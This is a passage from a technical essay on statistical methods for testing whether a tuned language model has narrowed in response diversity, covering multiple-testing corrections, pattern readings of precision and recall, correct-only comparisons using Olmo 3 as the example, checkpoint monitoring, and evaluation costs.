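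To claim that a model passes on every measure, each non-inferiority test can use the full 5% level. This is because the claim is false if the model falls short on even one measure, and the model has at most a 5% chance of wrongly passing the test for that measure. But requiring a pass on every test makes it more likely that a good model will fail. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing all three.

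An acceptable average can also hide a severe loss of diversity on a few prompts. If the collision probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 on two prompts out of 100 and stays at 0.1 on the rest, the overall ratio is only 1.08. The analyst should list the prompts with the largest changes and confirm those changes with new responses.

### Reading the results as a pattern

The baseline for precision and recall again comes from two reference samples. In the table, "same" means that the interval for the change from baseline lies within the tolerance, and "higher" or "lower" means that it lies entirely above or below the tolerance.

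| Repetition | Precision | Recall | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher or same | Same | Lower | Subset: kinds of response disappeared and few new ones appeared |
| Same | Lower | Lower | Replacement |
| Higher | Lower | Lower | Narrowing with some replacement |
| Higher | Same | Same | Contraction, or concentration on a few of the old kinds |
| Lower | Lower | Same | Widening |
| Same | Same | Same | No material change in range |
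| Any interval that crosses a tolerance limit | | | Undetermined on that measure |

The omnibus test can reject in any row. If it rejects while all three measures are unchanged, that suggests some other change, such as a new style.

Recall in this table should count kinds of response or use a fixed radius based on the reference sample. Otherwise a contraction could lower recall and be mistaken for a subset. To distinguish contraction from concentration, the analyst can count the responses in each cluster, because concentration makes the counts more uneven while contraction leaves them about the same.

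The subset reading is approximate, because unchanged precision shows at most that new kinds of response are rare under the chosen tolerance and grouping.

In the example with three p-values, the Holm results support increased repetition but are inconclusive about recall, and nobody has tested precision. Even with an omnibus p-value of .20, the model has probably narrowed, but the evidence doesn't show whether any kinds of response have disappeared.

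### Lost mistakes and lost good answers

A tuned model can match the subset pattern only because it has stopped making mistakes. For tasks with checkable answers, the analyst should repeat the comparison using only correct responses, following the split that Karouzos and colleagues used for Olmo 3.

Both models must have enough correct responses to the same prompts, which the Olmo 3 comparison did not require. This requirement limits the conclusion to problems that both models can solve.

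Both models must also contribute the same number of correct responses, because a larger sample covers more. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model gave about 8.5 correct answers out of 16 and the final Think model about 15. Using all of them would give Think almost twice as many chances to cover the base model's solutions. If one model has 8 correct answers to a prompt and the other has 15, the analyst can correct for this by drawing 8 of the 15 at random, computing the measures, and averaging over many draws.

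When a question has no correct answer, people can rate the responses without knowing which model wrote them. For contested questions, they should also label the view each response expresses. The diversity measures used for Olmo 3 could not identify these views.

### Checking a model during training

Developers may want to test every checkpoint, but if training changes nothing, ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. A simple solution is to divide the 5% among the planned tests, with a larger share for the model the developer intends to release. For example, the final test could use 3% and nine earlier tests about 0.2% each.

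The betting test allows unlimited checks as responses accumulate, and it could monitor narrowing if its score measured variety directly. A developer who wanted a separate result for each new checkpoint would have to restart the bets each time.

Reusing one reference sample for every checkpoint saves money but correlates the errors across comparisons. If that sample is unusually varied, every checkpoint will appear to have narrowed. After choosing a checkpoint, the developer also needs fresh responses from both the reference model and the chosen checkpoint, because the best diversity score is probably partly due to luck.

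### Costs and objections

An evaluation with 100 prompts and 20 responses per prompt needs 2,000 responses from the tuned model and 4,000 from the reference model for the baseline. The planted changes require a larger pool, perhaps 200 reference responses per prompt, but the analyst can reuse it for later tuned models. Comparing responses within prompts takes little compute, because a reference sample and a tuned sample of this size contain only 78,000 pairs that share a prompt, out of about 8 million pairs overall.

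The number of prompts needed grows quickly as the tolerance gets stricter. With the variation in the earlier example, if the average collision probability has not risen at all, about 94 prompts give an 80% chance of showing that any rise is less than 0.03. A tolerance of 0.02 requires about 210 prompts for the same chance.

Running more tests reduces the power of each one, because the correction for multiple testing becomes stricter. If one of three tests has to meet Holm's strictest threshold, it needs about 43% more data to keep 80% power than it would if run alone. With ten tests, it needs about 89% more. This is a good reason to leave out a test that detects the same planted changes as another. The case for leaving out recall or a repetition measure is weaker, because they can detect changes that the other tests would miss even with more data.

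Another objection is that a long list of results lets developers emphasize whichever one looks best. A plan written before sampling makes this harder, provided developers publish every planned result.

Reading the responses is the best way to discover patterns that no measure was designed to find, such as a recurring heroine or a stock opening. It doesn't replace statistical tests, though, because a reader would struggle to notice a drop from ten effective choices to eight, or to judge whether a second sample from the same model would look just as repetitive.
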